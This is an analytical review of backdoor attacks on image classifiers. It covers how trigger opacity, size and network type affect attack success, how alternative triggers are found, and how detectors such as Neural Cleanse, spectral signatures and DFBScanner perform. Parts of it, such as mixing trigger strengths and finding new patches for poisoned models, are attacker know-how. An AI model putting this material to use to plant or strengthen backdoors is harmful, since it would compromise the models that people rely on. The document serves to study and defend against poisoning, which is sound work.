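The model trained at 30% opacity responded to every bolder square, and to a fainter one most of the time. The model trained at full opacity responded to a square at 60% but hardly at all to one at 40%. The model trained at 20% didn't learn the trigger properly because it was too faint, and a bolder trigger at test time couldn't make up for that.

The likely reason is that a model trained on a bold trigger responds only weakly to fainter versions of it, as Flynn and colleagues found in simpler models.

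Lin and colleagues found support for this when they identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and measured their activity on clean and triggered images. The stronger the test trigger, the more clearly the activity differed between the two kinds of image. For the same test trigger, it differed less in models trained on stronger triggers.

In the second column of results, where the test trigger stays at 40% opacity, the ASR rises from 19.5% to 99.8% and then falls to 15.7% as the training trigger gets bolder. This matches the peak that Flynn and colleagues derived.

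#### Where the asymmetry breaks down

Making a patch larger at test time doesn't always have the same effect as making it bolder. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a flower 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 99.8% when its size was the same in training and testing. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the test flower to 12 pixels, the ASR fell to 37.2%, not far above the roughly 28% that counts as failure on that dataset. A Pokémon character still had an ASR of 99.6% when they enlarged it from 8 pixels to 24.

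Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of overlap between the training trigger and the later one. A bolder patch has the same shape in the same pixels, but a larger one moves its petals and edges to new places. If the larger and smaller versions share few pixels, the larger one is in effect a different pattern. As the flower and the Pokémon character show, two patterns can work equally well when the later trigger matches the training one but very differently when it doesn't.

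The effect of a mismatch also depends on the network. In another test, Lin and colleagues trained eight networks on a fully opaque square, with 10% of the images poisoned, and tested them with a square at 20% opacity. The ASR was 11% for the convolutional network ResNet-18 but 70% for SimpleViT, a vision transformer. Two other transformers behaved like ResNet-18, so using a transformer doesn't by itself explain the difference.

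#### Mixing strengths

An attacker who doesn't know how strong the test trigger will be can put triggers of several strengths in the training data. Lin and colleagues gave half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images a very faint square, at 10% opacity, and the other half a bolder one. They then tested each model over a range of opacities and recorded its lowest ASR. The best model trained on a single opacity had a lowest ASR of 10.61%, so it failed completely against at least one test opacity. The best mixture raised the lowest ASR to 92.77%.

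The paper's abstract reports 92.77% for mixing opacities of 100% and 10%, but its detailed results list that figure for 70% and 10%, and 66.98% for 100% and 10%. Either way, the improvement is large. The seven mixtures ranged from 67% to 93% with no clear trend, so their order may be partly due to chance.

The faint squares help even though models trained only on squares at 10% opacity barely learned the backdoor. Perhaps the model learns what to detect from the bold squares, and the faint ones then make it respond to weaker versions of the same pattern. If so, mixing opacities works in much the same way as varying a trigger's position.

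### New triggers found without the original

All of these tests started from the original trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked whether someone who has never seen the trigger or the training data could still control the model. They argued that anyone with access to the model can find another pattern that works, so the attacker isn't the only one who can use the backdoor.

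The researchers first made a smoothed version of the model, whose errors are easier for people to interpret, and computed image changes that misled it. In poisoned models, these changes often contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person then chose a suspicious region and used it, or just its main colour, as a new patch.

Sun and colleagues tried this on six poisoned models trained on ImageNet photographs. Three had two classes and three had five:

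| Attack used for poisoning | Classes | Original trigger | New patch | Random piece of the changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 20.4% |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The new patch worked better than the original in every model. The comparison somewhat favours the new patches, because the researchers made several for each model and, at least for the five-class BadNets model, the figure in the table is for the best one. They also used only 50 test images for the two-class models and 200 for the others, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Still, patches that looked very different from the original trigger clearly could activate the backdoors in these models.

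This seems hard to reconcile with a backdoor that fails when its trigger moves three pixels. Differences in training probably explain much of this. Sun and colleagues placed the original trigger at random locations, so the models had to respond to it anywhere. For four of the six models, they also trained only the last layer of an existing network, so those models had to rely on features the network already had.

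Colour may have been one of these features. When Sun and colleagues used triggers of different colours, the suspicious regions mostly had matching colours. If a model has learned "a patch of this colour" instead of the exact pattern, many patches can activate the backdoor. But colour can't be the whole explanation, because for a black-and-white trigger, two noisy patches that looked nothing like it had ASRs of 88.6% and 83.0%, compared with 75.8% for the original.

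#### The same search on clean models

To check whether new patches succeed simply because image classifiers are easy to fool, Sun and colleagues gave five people their method and a mixture of clean and poisoned models from the TrojAI programme. The patches these people made had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on the poisoned models and 6% on the clean ones. Random pieces of the changed images had an ASR of 8% on the poisoned models and 3% on the clean ones.

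This is good evidence that poisoning made the models vulnerable to many patches. The search didn't find the same weakness in clean models, but they could still have it. Tao and colleagues later used a more powerful search on normally trained models and found patches that worked as triggers in every model they examined. How a model compares with a clean one therefore depends on the search, so a fair test has to use the same search, with the same limits, on both.

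### The backdoor direction

Later research looked for new triggers in models whose original trigger no longer worked. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a region in a network's internal features, and that the original trigger is only one way to reach it.

Abad and colleagues averaged the 512 features that the network's last layer receives, first over clean images and then over the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

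d = (m_trig − m_clean) / ‖m_trig − m_clean‖

They then took the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved them along the direction d, without changing any pixels. Before the move, the model gave the target label an average probability of about 7%. This rose to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the features, and to close to 100% after the full distance. A single direction was therefore enough to reproduce the effect of this trigger, a small white patch, on many images.

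Many different pixel changes can shift the features in the same way because a network reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features. Suppose one feature is the sum of four pixel values, and the original trigger adds 8 to one of them. Adding 2 to each of the four looks different but also raises the feature by 8, so the last layer receives the same number. Real features are far more complicated, but the principle is the same.

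Abad and colleagues searched for alternative triggers by computing a small change to each image that raised the target label's score and moved the features along d. They did this before and after applying methods meant to remove the backdoor. Two of these methods, BAN and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), retrain the model to suppress it. The ASRs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
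|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Trigger that varies by image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences have reduced the original trigger's success to chance. But the results for these two defences are lower, from 63% to 87%. A third defence retrained the model on correctly labelled images that carried the original trigger. The original trigger usually stopped working, while the alternatives often remained highly effective.

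These alternatives also differ from the patches that Sun and colleagues found. Each is a change computed for a single image, so an attacker has no fixed pattern to print on a sticker. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a pattern that works on many images to future research.

### Whether the alternatives use the same backdoor

Adversarial perturbations can push even a clean model towards a chosen label, so the results after BAN and NAD have two possible explanations. Either the defences left part of the backdoor in place, or they removed it and the search found the weakness to adversarial perturbations that almost any image classifier has.

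Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, which worked no more often than chance, and concluded that clean models have no inherent backdoor region. That result covers only the original patches and warps. The alternative triggers came from a search, and the paper reports no such search on a clean model. The positive triggers of Huang and colleagues, which were also computed for each image, fooled a clean CIFAR-10 model about three times in four. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the network and the limits on the changes were different. Still, an ASR between 63% and 87% isn't obviously higher than a clean model would produce.

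Abad and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that a high ASR doesn't show whether a change exploits the backdoor or an unrelated weakness, so their search rewards movement along d. But a search optimised only for the target label did as well or slightly better on ResNet-18. With the largest permitted change, its ASR on CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor was 99.9%, compared with 99.8% for the search guided by d. On TinyImageNet the figures were 93.2% and 89.5%.

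#### What alignment can and can't show

The main evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore alignment, which is how far an alternative trigger moves the features along d. The guided search was designed to produce alignment and produced more of it than the plain search, but the plain search came fairly close without being designed to. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to reach it.

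There is a simpler explanation for the alignment. Abad and colleagues found that moving the features along d raises the target label's score a lot and changes the other scores little, so w, the last layer's weights for that label, must have a large component along d. Any search that tries to raise the target's score will tend to move the features along w, and so partly along d. Any successful push towards the target label should therefore produce some alignment with d, whether or not it uses something that the poisoning created.

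The definition of the region has the same weakness. At one point, Abad and colleagues define it as all the features that the last layer assigns to the target label. That includes the features of genuine images of the target class, and a clean model has such a region too. Under this definition, every image that the model misclassifies as the target has reached the backdoor region, so no such image could disprove the claim.

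Two further results are ambiguous. Abad and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models on the alternative triggers with correct labels, and a new search for triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time against patch, blend and warp backdoors. A persistent backdoor would explain this, but so would an ordinary weakness to adversarial perturbations, which brief retraining may not remove. The researchers also computed image changes meant to cause any wrong label, and the models chose the target label less often than most others, so the backdoor had evidently not made that label the easiest error to cause.

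A better test would take two models that differ only in whether their training data were poisoned, apply the same defence to both, and run the same search on each. If the alternatives succeeded 80% of the time on the poisoned model, the backdoor would explain little of that result if they also succeeded 75% of the time on the clean model, but most of it if they succeeded only 20% of the time there. One could also remove the component along d from the features and check whether the alternatives stop working while the model still recognises genuine images of the target class.

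Sun and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they used the same method to get 97% on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones. But nobody had tried to repair the models they used. Their results show that a different patch can activate an intact backdoor. The evidence that alternative triggers survive a defence still lacks a comparison with a clean model.

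## What detection and removal methods reveal

Defenders usually don't know a backdoor's trigger, so every defence relies on some assumption about what backdoors have in common. Some methods assume that the trigger has a certain look, for example that it is small. Others assume only that the model links the trigger to one label unusually strongly. If the strength of that link matters more than the pattern, the second kind of method should generalise better from patches to warps.

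### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small pattern

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues tested trained models by searching for small patterns that act like triggers. For example, changing a square of 16 pixels might be enough to make a backdoored model call any image a bird. A label with no backdoor should need a much larger change. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned ones.

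The search starts with one label, t, and adjusts a mask m and a pattern Δ to make this total as small as possible:

Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + λ|m|

The first term falls as more clean images receive the label t. The second term penalises large masks and is the sum of the mask's values, |m|, multiplied by a weight λ. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images received the label t when the pattern was applied.

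The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the mask sizes and their median. A label is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes of 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 76, 80, 84, 90 and 100. The median is 75 and the MAD is 9, so the smallest mask has an index of 63 / 13.3, or 4.7, and the defender flags its label. If that mask had a size of 55, its index would be 1.5 and the defender would miss the backdoor.

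Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models with triggers covering 7%. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for clean versions of the same models. The method also worked when they replaced the white squares with squares of randomly coloured pixels, so among small patches, colour made no difference to whether the search succeeded.

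The patterns the search found did not exactly match the triggers. For the white squares, the patterns appeared in the right place but sometimes had pixels missing. In the two face models with larger triggers, the patterns appeared elsewhere in the image, and their masks were only 9% and 16% of the original size. The attackers had designed those two triggers to activate particular neurons, which apparently made the models respond to other patterns as well.

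To remove the backdoors, Wang and colleagues added the patterns they had found to some clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained the models. The original triggers' ASRs fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean images alone left the ASR above 93% in the four models with white squares, where the new patterns closely resembled the originals, but reduced it to 10.9% and 0% in the two models where the patterns looked different. The fall in ASR in those two models is therefore not clear evidence that the original and new patterns use the same backdoor.

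### Why whole-image distortions strain the method

The trigger's size sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest mask. For a square of 4 × 4 pixels, the limit is 16. For a blend at 20% opacity over a 32 × 32 image, it is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, which may be no smaller than the masks for clean labels. The model may still respond to a much smaller pattern, but this is not guaranteed.

Wang and colleagues found this limit by enlarging a white square on German traffic signs. Once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target label's mask was about as large as the other labels' masks. The limit depends on the task. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in a face model with 1,283 labels, but only up to 18% on MNIST, which has ten labels.

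A warp changes each image differently, so no fixed m and Δ can reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) write in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing searches assume a static pattern of pixels and fail when the trigger is a change of style. Neural Cleanse did, however, find a small scattered pattern in Nguyen and Tran's first warp models, apparently because the models had learned a by-product of the warping.

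In 2026, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored models and 210 clean ones, after retuning its threshold for each dataset and network. On MNIST, where all the triggers were patches, it detected every backdoor and flagged no clean models. On the other three datasets, where the triggers also included blends, warps and reduced colour depth, it detected between 53% and 70% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of the clean models. Yu and colleagues give an overall detection rate of 45.3%, but their figures for the four datasets average 58.3%.

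### Spectral signatures: looking for a separate group

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) proposes a method that works without searching for the trigger. It is based on the assumption that a trained model's internal features separate the poisoned images in a class from the genuine ones, whatever the trigger looks like.

The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records the features h(x) of every image at one of the later layers. For each class, the defender subtracts the average features, h̄, and finds the direction v along which the centred features vary most. Each image then receives a score:

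score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker might have poisoned, and trains a new model on the rest.

For example, suppose the class "bird" has four real birds and one truck with a square, and the model describes each image with two features. Their averages are 2 and 0:

| Image | Features | After centring | Score |
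|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Bird B | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Bird C | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Bird D | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| Truck with square | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 64 |

The squared centred values add up to 82 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so v points along the first feature. The truck has by far the highest score, so the defender removes it.

The researchers prove that the method can separate the two groups reliably if the distance between their average features satisfies:

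distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The trigger's appearance doesn't enter the condition. If σ is 1, a distance of 7.7 is enough when 10% of the class is poisoned, but 24.5 is needed when 1% is. The square root of the poisoned share plays the same role in Seddik and Seddik's budget curve for linear models, but the distances here are between learned features, not pixels.

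The tests used single pixels and small X and L shapes, with false labels on CIFAR-10. In 18 runs with 250 poisoned images each, the method removed more of the poisoned images when the backdoor was stronger. It missed 57 when the attack success rate (ASR) was 74.2%, but none in any run with an ASR of 97.9% or more. The retrained model's ASR was only 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean model, so the 57 missed images did little harm.

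When the researchers applied the same calculation to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Detecting the poisoned images therefore depends more on how heavily the trained model weights the trigger than on the mark itself.

### Comparisons across attacks

Later comparisons were less favourable to this method. For BackdoorBench, published in 2024, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four networks, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They rated each defence by how far it reduced the ASR, minus any loss of clean accuracy:

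rating = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defence reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%, its rating is (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.965. A defence that changes neither figure gets 0.5.

Most defences easily removed the BadNets patch, but their ratings against the blended trigger were low on all four datasets. Both triggers are fixed patterns paired with false labels, and both normally reach a high attack success rate. The choice of trigger can therefore greatly affect how well defences work even when it has little effect on the attack's success.

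Spectral signatures and a similar early method called activation clustering were "quite ineffective" on every dataset. This counts against the prediction that methods that ignore the trigger's appearance will carry over well. One likely reason is that spectral signatures treats the poisoned images as a small minority of their class. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about half of the images labelled as the target class are poisoned. The average then lies midway between the clean and poisoned images, so both groups get similar scores. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that more of the backdoor survived spectral signatures as the poisoning rate rose.

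Four of the defences, including Neural Cleanse, retrain the model on a small set of clean images, and backdoors often survived these defences best at intermediate poisoning rates. To find out why, Wu and colleagues compared models poisoned at 5% and 10%. Before retraining, the 5% model classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly, while the 10% model classified only 92% correctly. Retraining therefore had more errors to correct in the 10% model and disturbed its backdoor more. A higher poisoning rate can thus produce a backdoor that has a higher attack success rate but is easier to remove.

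### A test of strength that still depends on appearance

Another way to look for a strong link between trigger and label is to alter a suspicious image and see whether the model still gives it the same label. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, examined a method that multiplies every pixel value by each whole number from 2 to 12 and scores the image by the share of the resulting copies that keep the original label. If the trigger determines the label, most copies should keep it.

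Poisoned images with the BadNets patch scored higher than clean images on average, but the scores varied a lot. With the blended trigger, the scores of poisoned and clean images were indistinguishable. Pal and colleagues traced this to the maximum pixel value of 255. If a trigger pixel of 100 is next to a background pixel of 90, multiplying the image by 3 turns both into 255, and the trigger vanishes. On CIFAR-10, the blended pattern had practically disappeared once they multiplied the image by 7.

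The test's results therefore depend on the trigger's appearance, even though the assumption behind it doesn't. A white square survives multiplication but a faint blend doesn't, no matter how strongly the model has learned them. Pal and colleagues improved the test by isolating the part of the image that determines the model's answer, much as Cognitive Distillation does, and multiplying only that part. They tested their version on patches, warps and clean-label attacks, and it often distinguished poisoned images from clean ones better than existing methods.

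### Traces in the final layer

Yu and colleagues avoid altering images by inspecting only the weights of a model's last layer. In that layer, each class i has its own list of weights, wᵢ, and a constant, bᵢ, called the bias. If a trigger changes the features by δ, it raises the target's score relative to class j by:

(w_t − w_j) · δ

Suppose the target class's score has to rise by 6. If the trigger adds 4 to one feature, an extra weight of 1.5 on that feature is enough. If it adds only 0.5, the extra weight would have to be 12, and training may raise the target's bias instead. A higher bias also raises the target's score on clean images, so training has to balance the two.

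The traces therefore vary, even between models with the same kind of trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the highest bias of any class. In a GoogLeNet with a blended trigger, the target class had unusually large weights. A detector that checks only the average weight found 64.1% of the backdoors in the set of 1,200 models and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the clean models.

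Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, combines up to 62 measurements of a model's weights and biases. It found 97.2% of the backdoors, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, and took about a millisecond per model. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it found the same share of backdoors but wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The triggers included patches, blends, warps, reduced colour depth and noise that varies by image.

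These results are the best evidence from any detector that backdoors have something in common whatever their pattern. But Yu and colleagues chose the measurements and thresholds using 864 other backdoored models with the same kinds of attack, which gave the detector an advantage it wouldn't have against a new kind of trigger. When they instead tuned it on a random half of the attacks and tested it on all of them, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 88.2%. Even if all of that drop came from the unfamiliar attacks, the detection rate for those fell by only about six percentage points.

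DFBScanner's detection rate depended more on the network than on the trigger pattern. In tests with eight different patches on CIFAR-10, it caught all 32 backdoored models of each of three network types and 31 of 32 of a fourth, but only 8 of 32 of a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues think the small network spreads the backdoor's traces over several final layers.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

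A vision transformer passes information between the small squares of an image, and a separate "class token" collects what the model needs for its answer. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, computed a backdoor direction at each layer of such models, much as Abad and colleagues did at the last layer. They then removed one of these directions, r, from each relevant weight matrix W:

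W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The new weights can no longer produce any output along r. Averaged over 33 models, the ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The triggers included patches, blends, warps, reduced colour depth and image-specific noise. The removal failed only for the blended trigger on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, and brought the ASR below 5% for every other attack.

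On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, whereas losing the target class altogether would have lowered it by nearly ten. The direction therefore mainly represents the trigger rather than genuine images of the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues needed the original trigger to find the direction, so this is an experiment on how backdoors work and not yet a practical defence. They also tested the repaired models only with the original triggers, so alternative triggers might still work.

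One direction was usually enough for both patches and distortions, but information about warps, reduced colour depth and image-specific noise reached the class token in earlier layers than information about fixed patches and blends. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a subtle distortion in each small square of the image separately, but has to combine information about position to detect a fixed pattern. The layers involved were similar across datasets and poisoning rates.

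Adversarial perturbations, small computed changes that push clean images to the target label, showed a similar divide. They moved middle-layer activations along the backdoor direction in models backdoored with warps or reduced colour depth, but not in models backdoored with the BadNets patch. Whether a newly computed trigger uses the planted backdoor may therefore depend on the original trigger.

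Karayalçin and colleagues also built a detector that needs neither images nor the trigger. It checks whether the weights of the early layers point unusually strongly towards one class. It easily detected warps and reduced colour depth, gave borderline results for image-specific noise, and failed on patches, which is almost the reverse of Neural Cleanse's record.

### When the trigger stops working

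Many people now download pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn images into lists of features for other systems to use. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects triggered images in such encoders by covering more and more of each image. A clean image's features change gradually as this happens. A triggered image's features hardly change while the trigger still works, then change abruptly once enough of the trigger is covered.

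The method divides the image into 256 cells and covers them in random order, up to three quarters of the total. It then groups the resulting feature lists by similarity and flags the image if they form more than one group. Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, one of them on two types of network:

| Attack | Trigger | Triggered images detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
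| BadEncoder | Patch | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | Patch | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional network | Patch | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | Patch | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The method worked as well on the whole-image trigger as on the patches. An older method that rebuilds images from their features detected 89% of BadEncoder's triggered images but only 7% of BadVision's. However, only one attack used a whole-image trigger, and each attack had its own encoder and test images, so the small differences in the table are weak evidence about the triggers.

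In the Drupe test, the attack succeeded on 90% of the triggered images that the method caught but on only 49% of those it missed. The method evidently responds more to the trigger's effect on the model than to its presence in the image.

Its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. In the same test, where 5% of the images had the trigger, the method flagged 523 triggered images and 2,138 clean ones, so about four out of five flagged images were clean.

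### Faint triggers, clean labels and strong natural features

Most of these successes involve strong backdoors. Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in their main tests, and most of their models had an ASR above 90%. Karayalçin and colleagues excluded models with an ASR below 90% from their averages. Neither result shows how well the methods would find a backdoor planted with a few dozen images. The separation condition for spectral signatures implies that a rarer trigger has to change the features more to be detectable, so a trigger that is both rare and faint is the hardest to find. Such triggers often fail as attacks too, but the one in *Checkerboard* needed only 20 images.

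Clean labels weaken the signal in another way. A truck labelled "bird" differs from real birds in almost every way, but a bird with a trigger may differ very little. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images of a target class, of which 100 were poisoned but looked correctly labelled. The researchers told the method which class to examine, and it was supposed to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. The features of the poisoned images were hardly separate from those of the rest of the class. Khaddaj and colleagues' search for the strongest feature did work against clean-label attacks. But all ten of the main attacks in Yu and colleagues' benchmark used false labels, so its high detection rates may not apply to clean-label attacks.

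A natural feature can also be as prominent as the trigger. In the worked example, suppose birds A and B had values of 7 and −7 for the second feature, perhaps because one is flying and the other is swimming. The second feature would then vary more than the first, with a total of 98 against 82. Birds A and B would each score 49 and the poisoned truck image would score 0, so the defender would remove two real birds and keep the truck.

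*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* merged CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to test its detection method on a somewhat more varied class. When the attacker labelled triggered cars as pets, the method still removed every poisoned image, so ordinary variety within a class need not hide a strong trigger.

False alarms on clean labels are harder to avoid. In the face model with 1,283 labels, Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoored label and 23 clean ones. Wang and colleagues point out that those 23 were easier to trigger than the rest, and that repairing them too lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.
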